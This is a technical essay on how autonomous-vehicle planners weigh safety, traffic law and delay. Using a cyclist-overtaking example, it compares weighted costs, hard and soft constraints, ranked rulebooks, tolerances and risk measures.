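A hard constraint acts like an infinite weight. If the double line is a hard constraint, the planner cannot choose WIDE PASS and must compare FOLLOW with CLOSE PASS. The car waits behind the cyclist if the harm weight is 10, but passes close to the cyclist if it is 5. An absolute rule about the line therefore does not make the car safe, but a second hard constraint, on the minimum distance to a cyclist, would rule out CLOSE PASS and leave only FOLLOW.

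Every added constraint makes it more likely that no trajectory satisfies them all. An oncoming van might drift into the car's lane when the only escape lies across the double line. Engineers call such a problem infeasible, and the software still has to do something. The usual remedy is a soft constraint, which the planner may break at a price:

$$\min_{z,\,s} \; J(z) + w\,s \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(z) \le s, \quad s \ge 0$$

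In this formula, $z$ is a trajectory, $J(z)$ is the total of its other penalties, and $g(z)$ is how far it takes the car over the line. The slack variable $s$ is the amount of violation the planner allows, which the formula penalizes with weight $w$. If $w$ is high enough, the planner sets $s$ to zero whenever it can, and otherwise breaks the rule by as little as possible.

Gerdes and Thornton (2016) warn in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* that setting enormous penalties for violating important constraints, for the sake of safety, causes numerical problems. When some penalties are orders of magnitude larger than others, the solution can become unstable, and the car may receive rapidly changing or extreme commands.

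### Duties, outcomes and a blocked lane

Gerdes and Thornton, engineers at Stanford University, compare these planning methods to moral theories. They liken a cost function to consequentialism, which judges an action by its results, and a constraint to deontology, which holds that some duties apply whatever the results. They conclude that a car needs both cost functions and constraints.

Gerdes and Thornton treat avoiding collisions as a constraint. They consider it more sensible to require the car to avoid a pedestrian, however abruptly it must steer, than to weight hitting one a million times as heavily as a sharp turn of the wheel. The constraint covers collisions rather than injuries because a car's sensors provide too little information to predict injuries well. If the car cannot avoid every collision, slack variables allow it to break the constraint at a penalty. The penalty is highest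 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, followed by another vehicle and then any other object. Gerdes and Thornton accept that this could sometimes cause heavy property damage to spare someone a minor injury, and they think society might tolerate that in exchange for clear rules.

Staying on the planned path and steering smoothly are costs:

$$J = C_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N} e(i)^2 + C_2 \sum_{j=1}^{N-1} \left| \delta(j+1) - \delta(j) \right|$$

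The error $e(i)$ is the car's distance from the desired path at time $i$, and $\delta$ is again the steering angle. Raising $C_2$ makes the car steer more gently but follow the path less closely.

Traffic laws look like constraints, but a planner could also treat them as costs. Gerdes and Thornton observe that people already do this, for instance when they roll through stop signs or cross a double yellow line to get round a double-parked car. They recommend that AVs treat laws as costs too, because a car that applied every rule rigidly could slow traffic and lose public support, although they admit that the idea of programming a robot to bend the law is unsettling.

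Gerdes and Thornton simulate a two-lane road with a shoulder, where an obstacle blocks the automated car's lane. If both lane boundaries are hard constraints, the car stops and cannot continue, which makes the blockage larger for everyone behind. If they are soft constraints, the result depends on the penalty for crossing each one. In a passing zone, where the penalty for crossing the centre line is low, the car passes the obstacle on the left, but the constraint against collisions allows this only when there is no oncoming traffic. Where passing is illegal because drivers cannot see far enough ahead, Gerdes and Thornton would keep the centre-line penalty high regardless of the delay. The car could then use the shoulder if that is safe.

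Thornton, Pan and colleagues (2017) developed the approach for vehicle control in *Incorporating Ethical Considerations Into Automated Vehicle Control*. According to Németh, their method puts duty-like rules into a predictive controller as constraints and outcome-like aims into its objective. Thornton's doctoral dissertation, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (2018), identifies following the path, avoiding obstacles and obeying traffic law as the aims whose relative weights matter most. It also reports experiments in which a real vehicle met an obstruction on a two-lane road with a double yellow line.

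Tech Briefs' video *Researchers Teach Human Ethics to Autonomous Cars* describes three settings for a car approaching an obstacle. When the line beside the oncoming lane was a strict constraint, the car came to a complete stop. When the controller allowed a crossing but kept it as small as possible, the car veered very close to the obstacle, which Thornton calls very uncomfortable for the people inside. Under the third setting, the car moved further into the oncoming lane and left the obstacle plenty of room. New Atlas' *Should autonomous vehicles be programmed to break the law?* adds that stopping in the road for a stray cardboard box might not be very safe.

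At the middle setting, a heavy penalty for crossing the line pushed a real car towards the obstacle beside it, the same mechanism that produced CLOSE PASS in the table. The obstacle was inanimate, so the passengers bore the discomfort. If it had been a cyclist, the same setting would have put most of the danger on the cyclist. The tests show that small changes to one controller can produce very different behaviour on the same road. They are much weaker evidence about which setting is right, and they used a stationary obstacle, which is far easier to pass than a cyclist who may swerve.

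Gerdes later took a stricter view of traffic law, saying in an interview with Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that an AV should break the law only when it must to avoid a collision. Under that policy, the risk of a crash could justify crossing the line but delay could not, so a car behind the cyclist would wait however long the zone was. A single penalty for crossing cannot express this policy, because the penalty is the same whether the car crosses to avoid a collision or to save time.

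### Where the weights come from

Engineers often tune the weights by hand. They run the car, watch what it does, change a weight and try again. The Stanford team describes its own method in much this way. Gerdes and Thornton suggest that a vehicle's role can guide the choice, so an automated taxi might put more weight on comfort, and an automated ambulance might keep a wider margin from pedestrians. Tuning is quick, but the result reflects the engineers' taste and the situations they happened to test.

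Passengers could set some of the weights themselves. *Variable trust control setting for autonomous vehicle highway navigation* proposes a predictive controller with a setting that would let users manage safety and comfort during overtaking. Giving passengers this choice seems reasonable for comfort but is harder to defend for safety, because a passenger who chose a bolder setting would also be choosing more risk for other road users, such as cyclists.

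Others have tried to bring more people into the decision. Stanford University's *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethics* (2015), a closed workshop held that September, invited about 30 participants from universities, law and industry to discuss practical problems, especially in programming. It widened the range of experts but did not consult the public. Reed Mobility (2024) used a survey, workshops and an advisory panel to study ethical goal functions, which are formulas meant to state what society wants a vehicle to pursue.

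Engineers still need to translate opinions from a workshop into numbers. In *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, Thornton, Lewis and colleagues use a method that links human values to engineering specifications and revises the design over several rounds. They apply it to a crosswalk with a blocked view, where the software chooses the car's acceleration based on how likely it is that a pedestrian is crossing. They tested the software on a real vehicle on a closed course.

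Weights can also come from recordings of human drivers. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people mostly choose low-cost trajectories and searches for the weights that best explain what they did. A common version assumes that

$$P(\text{trajectory}) \propto e^{-J(\text{trajectory})}$$

and adjusts the weights until the recorded trajectories are as probable as possible.

In the cyclist example, such recordings could narrow the range of possible values for $w$. Suppose the harm weight is known to be 10, and drivers always choose the option with the lowest weighted total. If they pass wide when following would delay them by 60 seconds, $w$ could be anything from 0 to 30. If the same drivers wait when following would delay them by only 30 seconds, with the same risks, $w$ must be between 10 and 30. More situations would narrow the range further. A workshop could do the same by asking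 people how long the car should wait.

Inverse reinforcement learning copies drivers' violations along with their skill, as does a network trained to imitate them. If drivers cross the line even when following would delay them only 20 seconds, the inferred $w$ falls below about 3.3, and a car with that weight will cross just as readily. The recordings show what people do, which may differ from what they think is right. Németh, who approaches the subject partly through Protestant theology, warns that reproducing human corruption in machines can lead to unethical decisions. Gibea and Uszkai (2026), in *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles*, object that end-to-end systems trained to imitate drivers lack an ethical framework to guide the copying. Inverse reinforcement learning has an advantage over direct imitation because it produces explicit weights. An engineer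 who finds that drivers put almost no value on not crossing the line can raise that weight before the car goes on the road.

### Do weights hide the value judgements?

Someone who sets $w$ to 29 is deciding how much delay justifies breaking a traffic rule, even though the setting looks technical. A reader also can't interpret a harm weight of 10 without knowing the unit of harm. Gerdes and Thornton themselves say that the trade-offs inside a cost function may obscure how important a goal is.

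Suryana and colleagues complain that existing ways of building ethical principles into planners don't show explicitly when those principles conflict. With $w$ at 29 and a harm weight of 10, WIDE PASS scores 68.5 and FOLLOW scores 70, and the planner picks the lower score. It sends WIDE PASS to the controls, but that output doesn't show that the two options almost tied or that the car is about to break a rule to save time.

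Gerdes and Thornton reply that costs and constraints make it possible for programmers, regulators and road users to discuss priorities openly. Human drivers make the same trade-offs, but few could say how many seconds of delay they would accept before crossing a double line. Anyone who has an AV's weights can calculate its threshold. With a harm weight of 10 and $w$ at 20, the car passes the cyclist if following would delay it by more than 45 seconds. A regulator who thought that threshold too low could ask for a higher $w$ and check the result in simulation by varying the length of the no-passing zone.

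This is a good reply, but it depends on the company disclosing its weights, and disclosure alone would not be enough. A regulator who saw a high penalty for crossing the line might reasonably expect a cautious car, but with a harm weight of 5, the car would squeeze past cyclists. The weights need to be tested together, across many situations, before anyone can judge the values they reflect.

### When weights can stand in for a strict priority

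Many people would refuse to give up any safety to save time, however much time it saved. A planner with strict priorities first minimizes harm, then rule-breaking among the equally safe options, and only then delay. Engineers often imitate this with very unequal weights, such as 100 for safety, 10 for law and 1 for comfort. In *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (2026), Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues at Torc Robotics, Daimler Truck's automated-trucking subsidiary, show that such ratios are the wrong thing to look at.

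Their test asks whether any available trajectory has a lower weighted cost than the one the strict priority would choose. If none does, the weights reproduce the priority in that situation. In the cyclist example, a strict priority on total harm selects FOLLOW. With a harm weight of $a$, FOLLOW is at least as cheap as the alternatives when

$$a + 1.5w \ge 55 \quad \text{and} \quad 9a \ge 55$$

A harm weight of 40 and a line weight of 4 have the recommended ratio of ten to one, but they give overtaking a total penalty of only $40 + 6 = 46$, so the car overtakes. Equal weights of 25 raise the penalty to 62.5, and the car waits. The ratio fails because each weight must also be large enough relative to the value of time, and a line weight of 4 is too small.

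Hajieghrary and colleagues found the same pattern in driving data. In nine of the eleven scenario classes for which they could calibrate weights, the calibrated weights for the three tiers were nearly equal, at about 1:1:1 or 2:1:1. Where the data limited the weights, comfort rules needed a weight of at least about 89, compared with the usual 10. In simulated driving with 25 rules, the calibrated weights roughly doubled the planner's precision on events involving legal rules, compared with a matched set of conventional weights.

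The shape of the penalty also affects whether the planner follows a rule strictly. Suppose each metre the car moves over the line lowers its other penalties by 20. With a penalty of $w$ per metre, any $w$ above 20 keeps the car in its lane. Many controllers square the violation instead, because smooth curves are easier to optimize. The planner then minimizes $-20y + wy^2$, where $y$ is the distance over the line, and the best choice is $y = 10/w$. A weight of 100 leaves the car 10 centimetres over, and a weight of 1,000 leaves it 1 centimetre over. Hajieghrary and colleagues prove more generally that when other aims conflict with a rule in this way, no finite weight on a squared penalty exactly reproduces strict priority for the rule.

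These proofs assume a convex problem, in which a blend of two permitted trajectories is also permitted. Overtaking can break that assumption, because the average of a path to the left of an obstacle and a path to its right hits the obstacle. The Torc researchers handle such cases by solving a simplified version of the problem close to the current trajectory, so the guarantee holds only near that trajectory.

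Even when a set of weights reproduces the strict priority, it rarely does so for long. In the cyclist example, equal weights of 25 work when following the cyclist adds 60 seconds, but if a longer zone raised the delay to 80 seconds with the same risks, those weights would make the car overtake. In the simulations, no set of weights stayed valid at every sampled moment of a drive, and the median set lasted one sampling interval. Computing the strict priority exactly avoids the problem, but with three tiers of rules it takes four optimizations at every step instead of one. Hajieghrary and colleagues therefore suggest using the weighted sum most of the time and switching to the exact method when a monitor detects that the weights have stopped working, although their monitor caught only some of the failures.

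## What changes when rules are ranked instead of weighted?

In a weighted sum, enough saved seconds can always outweigh a little extra harm. A ranking rules that exchange out.

Much of the recent work on ranked driving rules builds on the rulebook, a framework that Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, developed for the self-driving cars of a company called nuTonomy. Its basic unit is the rule, a function that gives every possible outcome a number:

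$$r : \Xi \to \mathbb{R}_{\ge 0}$$

Here $\Xi$ is the set of outcomes, and each outcome includes the movements of the car and of everyone around it. A value of 0 means full compliance, and a larger value means a worse violation. A rule in this sense can measure delay, discomfort, harm or how far the car crosses a line.

How a rule scores violations matters most when the car cannot comply. Suppose a speed-limit rule scores a car 0 if it stays below 45 kilometres per hour throughout and 1 otherwise. Once the car has exceeded the limit, slowing down again does not improve its score. If the rule instead counts the seconds spent above the limit, the car will get back under it as soon as it can. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring a collision with a person by the kinetic energy transferred to the body, so that braking still improves the score when the car can no longer avoid the collision. Even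 when hard constraints would rule out every option, a rulebook lets the car choose the least bad outcome, because every outcome has a score on every rule.

### How a rulebook compares two outcomes

A rulebook is a finite set of rules with a pre-order. A pre-order is a ranking that may contain ties and leave some pairs unranked, but it must be consistent (if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C). *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives an example of each relation. Avoiding collisions outranks using turn signals correctly. Staying on the drivable surface and respecting the direction of the lane have equal rank. The safety of property and the safety of animals are incomparable, which means that neither ranks above the other and they are not tied.

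Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ when

$$\text{for every } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ there is a rule } r' > r \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

In words, $x$ may do worse than $y$ on a rule only if it does better on some higher-ranked rule. Censi and colleagues prove that these comparisons are never circular, so they cannot rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

In their simplest example, a car on a road with a double solid line is approaching an obstacle too fast to stop. Trajectory $a$ stays in the lane and hits the obstacle, and trajectory $b$ crosses the line and hits nothing. The rule against collisions outranks the rule against crossing the line, so trajectory $b$ is preferred, however far it goes into the other lane. The example assumes that nobody is coming the other way.

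In a harder version, an oncoming vehicle occupies the other lane and the car cannot avoid hitting something. Censi and colleagues tested this with the planner for nuTonomy's research car. They made the software act as if two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, while the car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second. With braking limited to 3.5 metres per second squared, the car needed almost 13 metres to stop. Under a single collision rule that measured impact speed, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room for braking. The researchers then split the rule in two, ranking collisions for which the car would be at fault above those caused by others. The planner now stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving against the traffic there, at a higher speed than if it had swerved. The new order reduced the company's liability but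 made the crash more violent, a moral choice that a reader could easily miss in a diagram of ranked rules.

### Rules that nobody has ranked

Incomparable rules leave some choices open. Censi and colleagues illustrate this with a car that has an obstacle in its lane and four possible trajectories. Trajectory $a$ stays blocked behind the obstacle, $b$ squeezes past inside the lane, and $c$ and $d$ cross the lane boundary and leave plenty of room, with $d$ taking the longer path. The rule against being blocked ranks highest and path length ranks lowest. Lane keeping and clearance from the obstacle rank between those two and are incomparable with each other.

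All three passing trajectories beat $a$, and $c$ beats $d$ because it is shorter. Neither $b$ nor $c$ beats the other, because $b$ breaks only the clearance rule and $c$ breaks only the lane rule. If an engineer ranks lane keeping above clearance, $b$ wins, and under the opposite order $c$ wins. When the research car's planner overtook a stationary vehicle, it stayed in its lane and passed close with lane keeping ranked higher, and it crossed the lane boundary with clearance ranked higher. If the obstacle were a cyclist, these maneuvers would be CLOSE PASS and WIDE PASS.

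Censi and colleagues consider such gaps a strength. They picture a regulator publishing a short rulebook that fixes the most important priorities, with manufacturers adding detail until it settles every choice. They allow three changes: ranking two unordered rules, merging rules of equal rank into one, and adding a new rule below all the others. They prove that none of these changes can reverse a strict preference in the original rulebook. A manufacturer could therefore adapt a national rulebook to a city without weakening it.

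In this framework, a weighted sum is the case in which every rule has the same rank. In the cyclist example, each of the three options is worse than each of the others on some count, so a rulebook that only gave harm, delay and line crossing equal rank could not choose between any two of them. An engineer who merges the three rules into $w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + w_3 r_3$ gets an answer, but must again decide the exchange rates between them. At the opposite extreme, every rule has its own rank. This is called a lexicographic ordering, after the way a dictionary sorts words, in which the second letter matters only when the first letters match.

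Most practical rulebooks combine the two approaches, ranking groups of rules and weighting the rules within each group. In another nuTonomy test, a car had to change lanes near a junction, and the engineers merged the rule against late lane changes with one against turning sharply. The planned path still depended on the coefficient used to combine the two rules.

### The cyclist and the size of the tolerance

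A rulebook that ranks harm strictly first always selects FOLLOW, because its total harm is 1, compared with 2 for WIDE PASS and 10 for CLOSE PASS. If those harms stayed the same, the car would wait behind the cyclist for an hour. (In practice, following for longer also adds risk. If the harm grew in proportion to the distance, FOLLOW would reach 2 in a no-passing zone of 600 metres, and in a longer one the ranking would choose WIDE PASS on safety grounds alone.)

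A weakness of strict ranking is that a negligible difference on the top rule overrides every rule below it. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) compares a trajectory that scores 3.005 on the first rule and 100 on the second with one that scores 3.006 and 2. The strict order picks the first trajectory because its first score is 0.001 lower. Similarly, WIDE PASS would still lose to FOLLOW if its harm were 1.001, although no forecast of a cyclist's movements is anywhere near that precise.

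The usual remedy is a tolerance. Wongpiromsarn replaces each rule with

$$r_{\text{risk}}(\tau) = \max\{\rho_r(\tau) - \gamma_r,\; 0\}$$

where $\rho_r(\tau)$ is the risk of breaking rule $r$ on trajectory $\tau$ and $\gamma_r$ is a threshold. Every trajectory below the threshold scores 0, so lower-ranked rules decide between them. If the threshold for harm is 3, FOLLOW and WIDE PASS both score 0 and CLOSE PASS scores 7. CLOSE PASS is out, and the choice between the other two depends on which rule comes next. FOLLOW wins if the line ranks second, and WIDE PASS wins if progress does. If the rulebook leaves the line and progress incomparable, it permits both.

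Other thresholds give other results, again with the invented numbers of the example:

| Tolerated harm | Order: harm, line, progress | Order: harm, progress, line |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | FOLLOW | FOLLOW |
| From 2 to just under 10 | FOLLOW | WIDE PASS |
| 10 or more | CLOSE PASS | CLOSE PASS |

A company could publish the cautious-sounding order "harm, then the line, then progress", but its cars' behaviour would still depend on the tolerance, which sets how much harm counts as none. With a tolerance of 9 the cars would wait behind the cyclist, and with a tolerance of 10 they would squeeze past, which is the most dangerous option in the table. A regulator therefore can't predict much about what the cars will do from the order alone, and choosing the tolerance is as important ethically as choosing the ranking.

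A tolerance also has a drawback, because the safety rule ignores any harm below the threshold. With a threshold of 3 and progress ranked second, the planner would choose a trajectory with a harm of 2.9 over one with a harm of 0.1 to save one second. A weighted sum with a sensible weight on harm would favor the safer trajectory. An engineer can add the full harm score back as the lowest rule, but it would then affect only the choice between trajectories with exactly equal delays. Across a fleet that overtakes cyclists millions of times a year, harms that each fall below the threshold could add up to many injuries that the ranking ignored.

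### Scoring rules in temporal logic

Before a computer can rank anything, engineers have to turn the traffic code into formulas. Many use signal temporal logic, a language for statements about quantities that change over time. It has operators such as "always" and "eventually", and it can express a rule like "stop at the sign for at least one second before driving on". Each formula also has a robustness, a number that is positive if the trajectory meets the rule and negative if it breaks it. If $m(t)$ is the car's margin at time $t$, such as its distance from the centre line, then

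$$\rho_{\text{always}} = \min_t m(t), \qquad \rho_{\text{eventually}} = \max_t m(t)$$

On WIDE PASS, the rule "always stay on your own side" has a robustness of −1.5 because the car is 1.5 metres over the line at the worst moment, so the violation is 1.5.

Halder and colleagues point out that this standard measure records only the worst moment of a violation, so a car that returns to its lane after passing scores the same as one that stays in the oncoming lane. A measure that counts only time ignores how deep the violation is. In a simulation where the car had to make way for an ambulance, a planner using such a measure drove off the road and did not come back. The researchers combined the depth of a violation with its remaining duration, and their car pulled over and returned promptly. A single setting determines whether the planner prefers a short, deep crossing of the line or a long, shallow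 one, so even one rule can involve a trade-off.

### Giving up the lowest rules first

Given the scores, a planner can apply a strict ranking by giving up rules only when it can't satisfy them all. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) sorts the rules into classes and ranks the classes in a fixed order, so that any two rules can be compared. The planner first looks for a trajectory that satisfies every rule. If none exists, it relaxes the lowest class and tries again. If that fails, it relaxes the second-lowest class alone, then the two lowest together, then the third-lowest alone, and so on. With $N$ classes, this can take up to $2^N$ attempts. The planner also minimizes how far it breaks the rules it has relaxed.

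Xiao and colleagues tested the method in three simulated scenes with eight rules, including clearance from pedestrians and vehicles, lane keeping, comfort and a minimum speed. In one scene, the car had to get past a parked vehicle, a moving vehicle and a pedestrian. The required clearances grow with speed, so no trajectory could meet all the rules. The car slowed below the minimum speed, a violation of 0.539 on a scale from 0 to 1, and kept every other rule.

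In the most revealing scene, a pedestrian has just climbed out of a parked vehicle. The planner again relaxed only the minimum speed rule, and the car stopped behind the parked vehicle. This was correct under the ranking, but the researchers said it might not be desirable. They then also relaxed the lane keeping and comfort rules and found a trajectory around the vehicle, with violations of 0.058 for lane keeping and 0.359 for minimum speed. Nothing in the ranking required this extra step; they took it because they disliked the result. This is good evidence that a strict ranking can fail by its designers' own standards, in a scene much like a car stuck behind a cyclist.

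The same method can judge a trajectory after the fact, failing it if the planner can find a better one. In another scene, a hand-drawn trajectory came slightly too close to a pedestrian, a violation of 0.01. It failed because the planner found a path that kept the required distance from every pedestrian and vehicle and broke only two lower-ranked rules, lane keeping (by 0.124) and minimum speed (by 0.111). Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the test would also fail a trajectory if the alternative were only slightly better, and they suggest a "provisional pass" for such cases, which amounts to a tolerance.

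These tests gave the planner everyone else's movements for the whole scene in advance. A longer version of the work, *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021), adds a planner that uses only information from within sensor range and switches rules on and off as pedestrians or parked cars come into view.

### Rewards that preserve the ranking

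Up to $2^N$ attempts is too many for a car that has to replan several times a second. Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, found a way to fold the ranking into one formula. For $N$ rules in order of priority, with robustness values $\rho_i$ scaled to lie between $-a/2$ and $a/2$, the reward is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( a^{\,N-i+1}\,\text{step}(\rho_i) + \frac{\rho_i}{N} \right), \qquad a > 2$$

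The step function is 1 if the trajectory satisfies the rule and 0 if it doesn't. Satisfying a rule earns a larger reward than satisfying all the lower-ranked rules together. With three rules and the researchers' value of $a = 2.01$, the rewards are about 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01, and the lower two add up to 6.05. The small second term distinguishes between trajectories that satisfy the same rules.

In the cyclist example, suppose the rules are a harm below 3, no crossing of the line, and a delay of less than 10 seconds, in that order. Leaving out the small term, FOLLOW scores 12.16 for satisfying the rules on harm and the line, WIDE PASS scores 10.13 for harm and delay, and CLOSE PASS scores 6.05 for the line and delay. The car therefore follows the cyclist. The formula needs a cut-off for every rule, so the tolerances must be set before the ranking can be applied. Above a cut-off, the main term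 doesn't distinguish a slight violation from a gross one.

The planner first scores 7,776 rough trajectories, made by combining hard braking or acceleration with steering left, straight or right. It then refines the best one in small steps, using a smooth version of the formula. Each plan took less than 0.1 seconds on an open road and at most about 0.13 seconds at a junction. The refinement may stop at a trajectory that is better only than similar ones, so the planner can miss the top-scoring trajectory even though the formula's guarantee about the scores holds.

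Veer and colleagues simulated six scenes. On the open road, avoiding collisions came first, followed by not crossing a solid line, not crossing a dashed line, ending up parallel to the lane, and then a minimum and a maximum speed. In three of the scenes, a stationary car blocked the lane, and the AV's speed or the traffic alongside varied. When the AV was too fast to stop and the next lane had a gap, it changed lanes across the dashed line. When another car filled the gap, it drove over the solid line onto the shoulder. When the AV was slow enough to stop, it stopped and stayed there, because both line rules outranked the minimum speed. These outcomes follow from the ranking, but a passenger might find it odd that the AV would either drive on the shoulder or wait indefinitely depending on how fast it arrived.

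In the fourth road scene, a badly parked car blocked only part of the lane, and the AV got past without breaking any rule. At a junction with a stop sign, it stopped for a second, then waited for a crossing car or went first if that car was still far away.

### Turning ranks back into numbers

Halder and colleagues round the rule violations to combine tolerance and speed. They divide the range of each violation into intervals and compare only the interval numbers, so two trajectories in the same interval tie on that rule. They then use the interval numbers as the digits of a single number, with the most important rule on the left.

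Ranked rules can be applied by giving each option a decimal number, with one digit per rule and the highest-ranked rule first. Here the digits count harm in steps of 3, line crossing in steps of 1 metre and delay in steps of 10 seconds, all rounded up. The planner picks the option with the lowest number. With harm first and line crossing second, FOLLOW is 106, WIDE PASS 121 and CLOSE PASS 401, so the planner picks FOLLOW. With delay second, the numbers are 160, 112 and 410, so it picks WIDE PASS. Halder and colleagues use the same method with binary digits.

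This is a weighted sum with weights of 100, 10 and 1. Similar ratios failed to reproduce strict priorities in the tests of weighted planners at Torc Robotics, but they work here because no digit can exceed 9, so the lower digits can never add up to enough to outweigh a difference in a higher one. Once an engineer has decided which differences are too small to matter, ordinary weights can express the ranking exactly.

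The researchers compared their planner with the step-by-step method on 1,750 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of simulated traffic scenes, using 12 ranked rules. Their planner took an average of 0.38 seconds per plan, while the step-by-step method took 4.9 seconds. The step-by-step version, which also relied on random sampling, found no solution in 51.3 percent of the scenarios. In the rest, the two gave nearly identical results. The new planner's average time is still longer than the 0.2-second steps in which the simulated car moved, and the team has not yet tested it on a real vehicle.

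Rounding can also reverse the order of two trajectories. If both fall in the same interval on a higher-ranked rule, a lower-ranked rule may favor the one that a strict comparison would have rejected. Halder and colleagues show that finer intervals make such reversals less harmful, and they recommend using enough intervals to stay close to the strict result. But finer intervals also bring back the sensitivity to tiny differences that rounding was meant to remove. The right width depends on which differences in harm people are willing to ignore, so no experiment can find it.

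Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) use a looser alternative to strict ranking in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*. They sort nine families of rules into four tiers, for safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. Each tier has a slack variable, and the penalties on the squared slacks are 100 million, 100,000, 100 and 1. A large enough gain in efficiency can still outweigh a small safety violation, so the researchers describe the tiers as a bias towards the ranking. In return, the controller is fast, replanning ten times a second with a median calculation time of 28 milliseconds and a maximum of 104 under a time limit.

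The researchers tested the controller on 150 simulated scenes built from Waymo's recordings of real traffic, with other vehicles reacting to the car. The controller complied with 16 safety and traffic rules 93.6 percent of the time, compared with 93.7 percent for a replay of the human driver and 91.8 and 91.5 percent for two other planners. When the researchers gave all four tiers the same penalty, the controller's gap with the human driver grew from 0.04 to 0.91 percentage points. When they raised every penalty to 100 million, the gap was 1.03 points. The improvement therefore came from ranking the tiers, not from strict penalties in general.

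Although the averages don't show it, the controller did worse than the human driver at staying off surfaces it should not drive on (by 2.9 points), keeping to the speed limit (2.3 points) and keeping out of bike lanes (1 point). It scored 98.9 percent on keeping its distance when passing cyclists and the human scored 99.3 percent, a difference too small to mean much. These percentages also count moments when a rule did not apply, so a car that rarely meets cyclists scores well on passing them almost automatically.

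The controller records at every step how far it has relaxed each rule, which addresses the complaint that weighted planners break rules without a trace. In the scenes the researchers audited, it relaxed its collision rule in 2.5 percent of steps and its rule about staying near the intended route in about 17 percent. After a pass like WIDE PASS, an engineer could use this record to see which rule the controller relaxed and by how much, if it had a rule about the centre line.

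### When the future is uncertain

The original rulebook compares complete outcomes, including what other road users did, but a planner has to choose before they have acted. Several of the planners above deal with this by assuming that other road users will keep their current speed and direction. That assumption fails when, for example, a cyclist swerves to avoid a drain cover.

Wongpiromsarn's version gives each rule a risk measure, which reduces many possible violations to one number. The measure may be the average, the worst case or something in between. The theory also allows for the car's movements changing what others do. For instance, slowing down near a crosswalk makes a pedestrian more likely to step out. Wongpiromsarn proves that the resulting comparisons are still never circular. The choice of the best trajectory is also easier to explain, because any alternative that does better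 on one rule must do worse on another that is not lower in priority.

The choice of risk measure can change the decision as much as the order of the rules can. Suppose WIDE PASS causes no harm in 99 passes out of 100 and a harm of 200 in the other, which gives the average of 2 used in the example. For simplicity, suppose also that FOLLOW always causes a harm of 1. The tolerated harm is 3, and progress ranks second.

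| Risk measure | FOLLOW | WIDE PASS | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 2 | WIDE PASS |
| Level that 95 percent of cases do not exceed | 1 | 0 | WIDE PASS |
| Average of the worst 5 percent | 1 | 40 | FOLLOW |
| Worst case | 1 | 200 | FOLLOW |

The second measure, value at risk, makes overtaking look perfectly safe because the disaster is less likely than the cut-off probability. The third, conditional value at risk, accounts for how bad the rare cases are. A planner that always used the worst case would hardly move, like a car under an absolute ban on harming people.

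Risk-aware rulebooks therefore give a sound answer to the objection that rankings ignore uncertainty, but they require one more value judgment for every rule. They also depend on accurate probabilities. If the prediction software puts the chance of an oncoming car at 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 100, WIDE PASS will pass tests it should fail, however the rules are ranked.

### Who decides the order?

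The published rankings all put collision avoidance at or near the top. They differ on whether making progress ranks above staying in the lane, which is the conflict that matters most when a car is behind a slow cyclist. In the nuTonomy example with four trajectories, the rule against being blocked outranks lane keeping, so the car drives around the obstacle. Xiao et al. and Veer et al. rank lane keeping above minimum speed, and their cars stop.

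Halder and colleagues use both orders in one paper. Their introductory example, with a broken-down vehicle, puts progress above staying in the lane. Their list of 12 rules puts staying in the lane sixth, keeping up the flow of traffic tenth and keeping to the schedule last. The flow rule also doesn't apply when a slow vehicle is ahead in the same lane, so a car with that list would have little reason to pass the cyclist except to keep to its schedule, which every other rule outranks.

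The difference between these examples may be reasonable, since a broken-down vehicle will not move and a cyclist will. Engineers can write such distinctions into the rules, as Halder and colleagues do with a rule about making way that applies only when an ambulance is close. The nuTonomy rule against being blocked also depends on the situation, and as written it might never apply to a cyclist, who is slow but still moving. Engineers then have to set a boundary for each condition, such as the speed below which a vehicle counts as an obstruction.

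Censi and colleagues' production software had about 15 rules, but they estimated that full coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals, in roughly a dozen ranked groups. They put human safety at the top and called the other priorities between groups "open for discussion". They thought national or global regulations should set the important priorities after an informed public debate, rather than leaving engineers to choose them alone.

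Researchers can inform the debate over how to rank the rules by comparing a proposed order with people's judgments of real or simulated driving. The Reasonable Crowd project did this, and Veer and colleagues cite it as a sign that ranked rules can model human driving well. A ranking is easier to debate than a list of weights, because a person without technical training can say whether staying on one side of the centre line should matter more than avoiding a minute's delay. The tolerances are harder to discuss in public, because people must say how much harm to a cyclist a car may treat as zero.

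## Whose risk counts, and how should it be shared?

The planners described so far mostly use a single number for harm, which doesn't show who bears the risk. To account for that, a planner needs a separate estimate of each person's risk and a principle for comparing the estimates.

### Estimating one person's risk

Geisslinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich published a planner of this kind in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023. It generates many candidate trajectories and calculates the risk each poses to every road user the car has detected.

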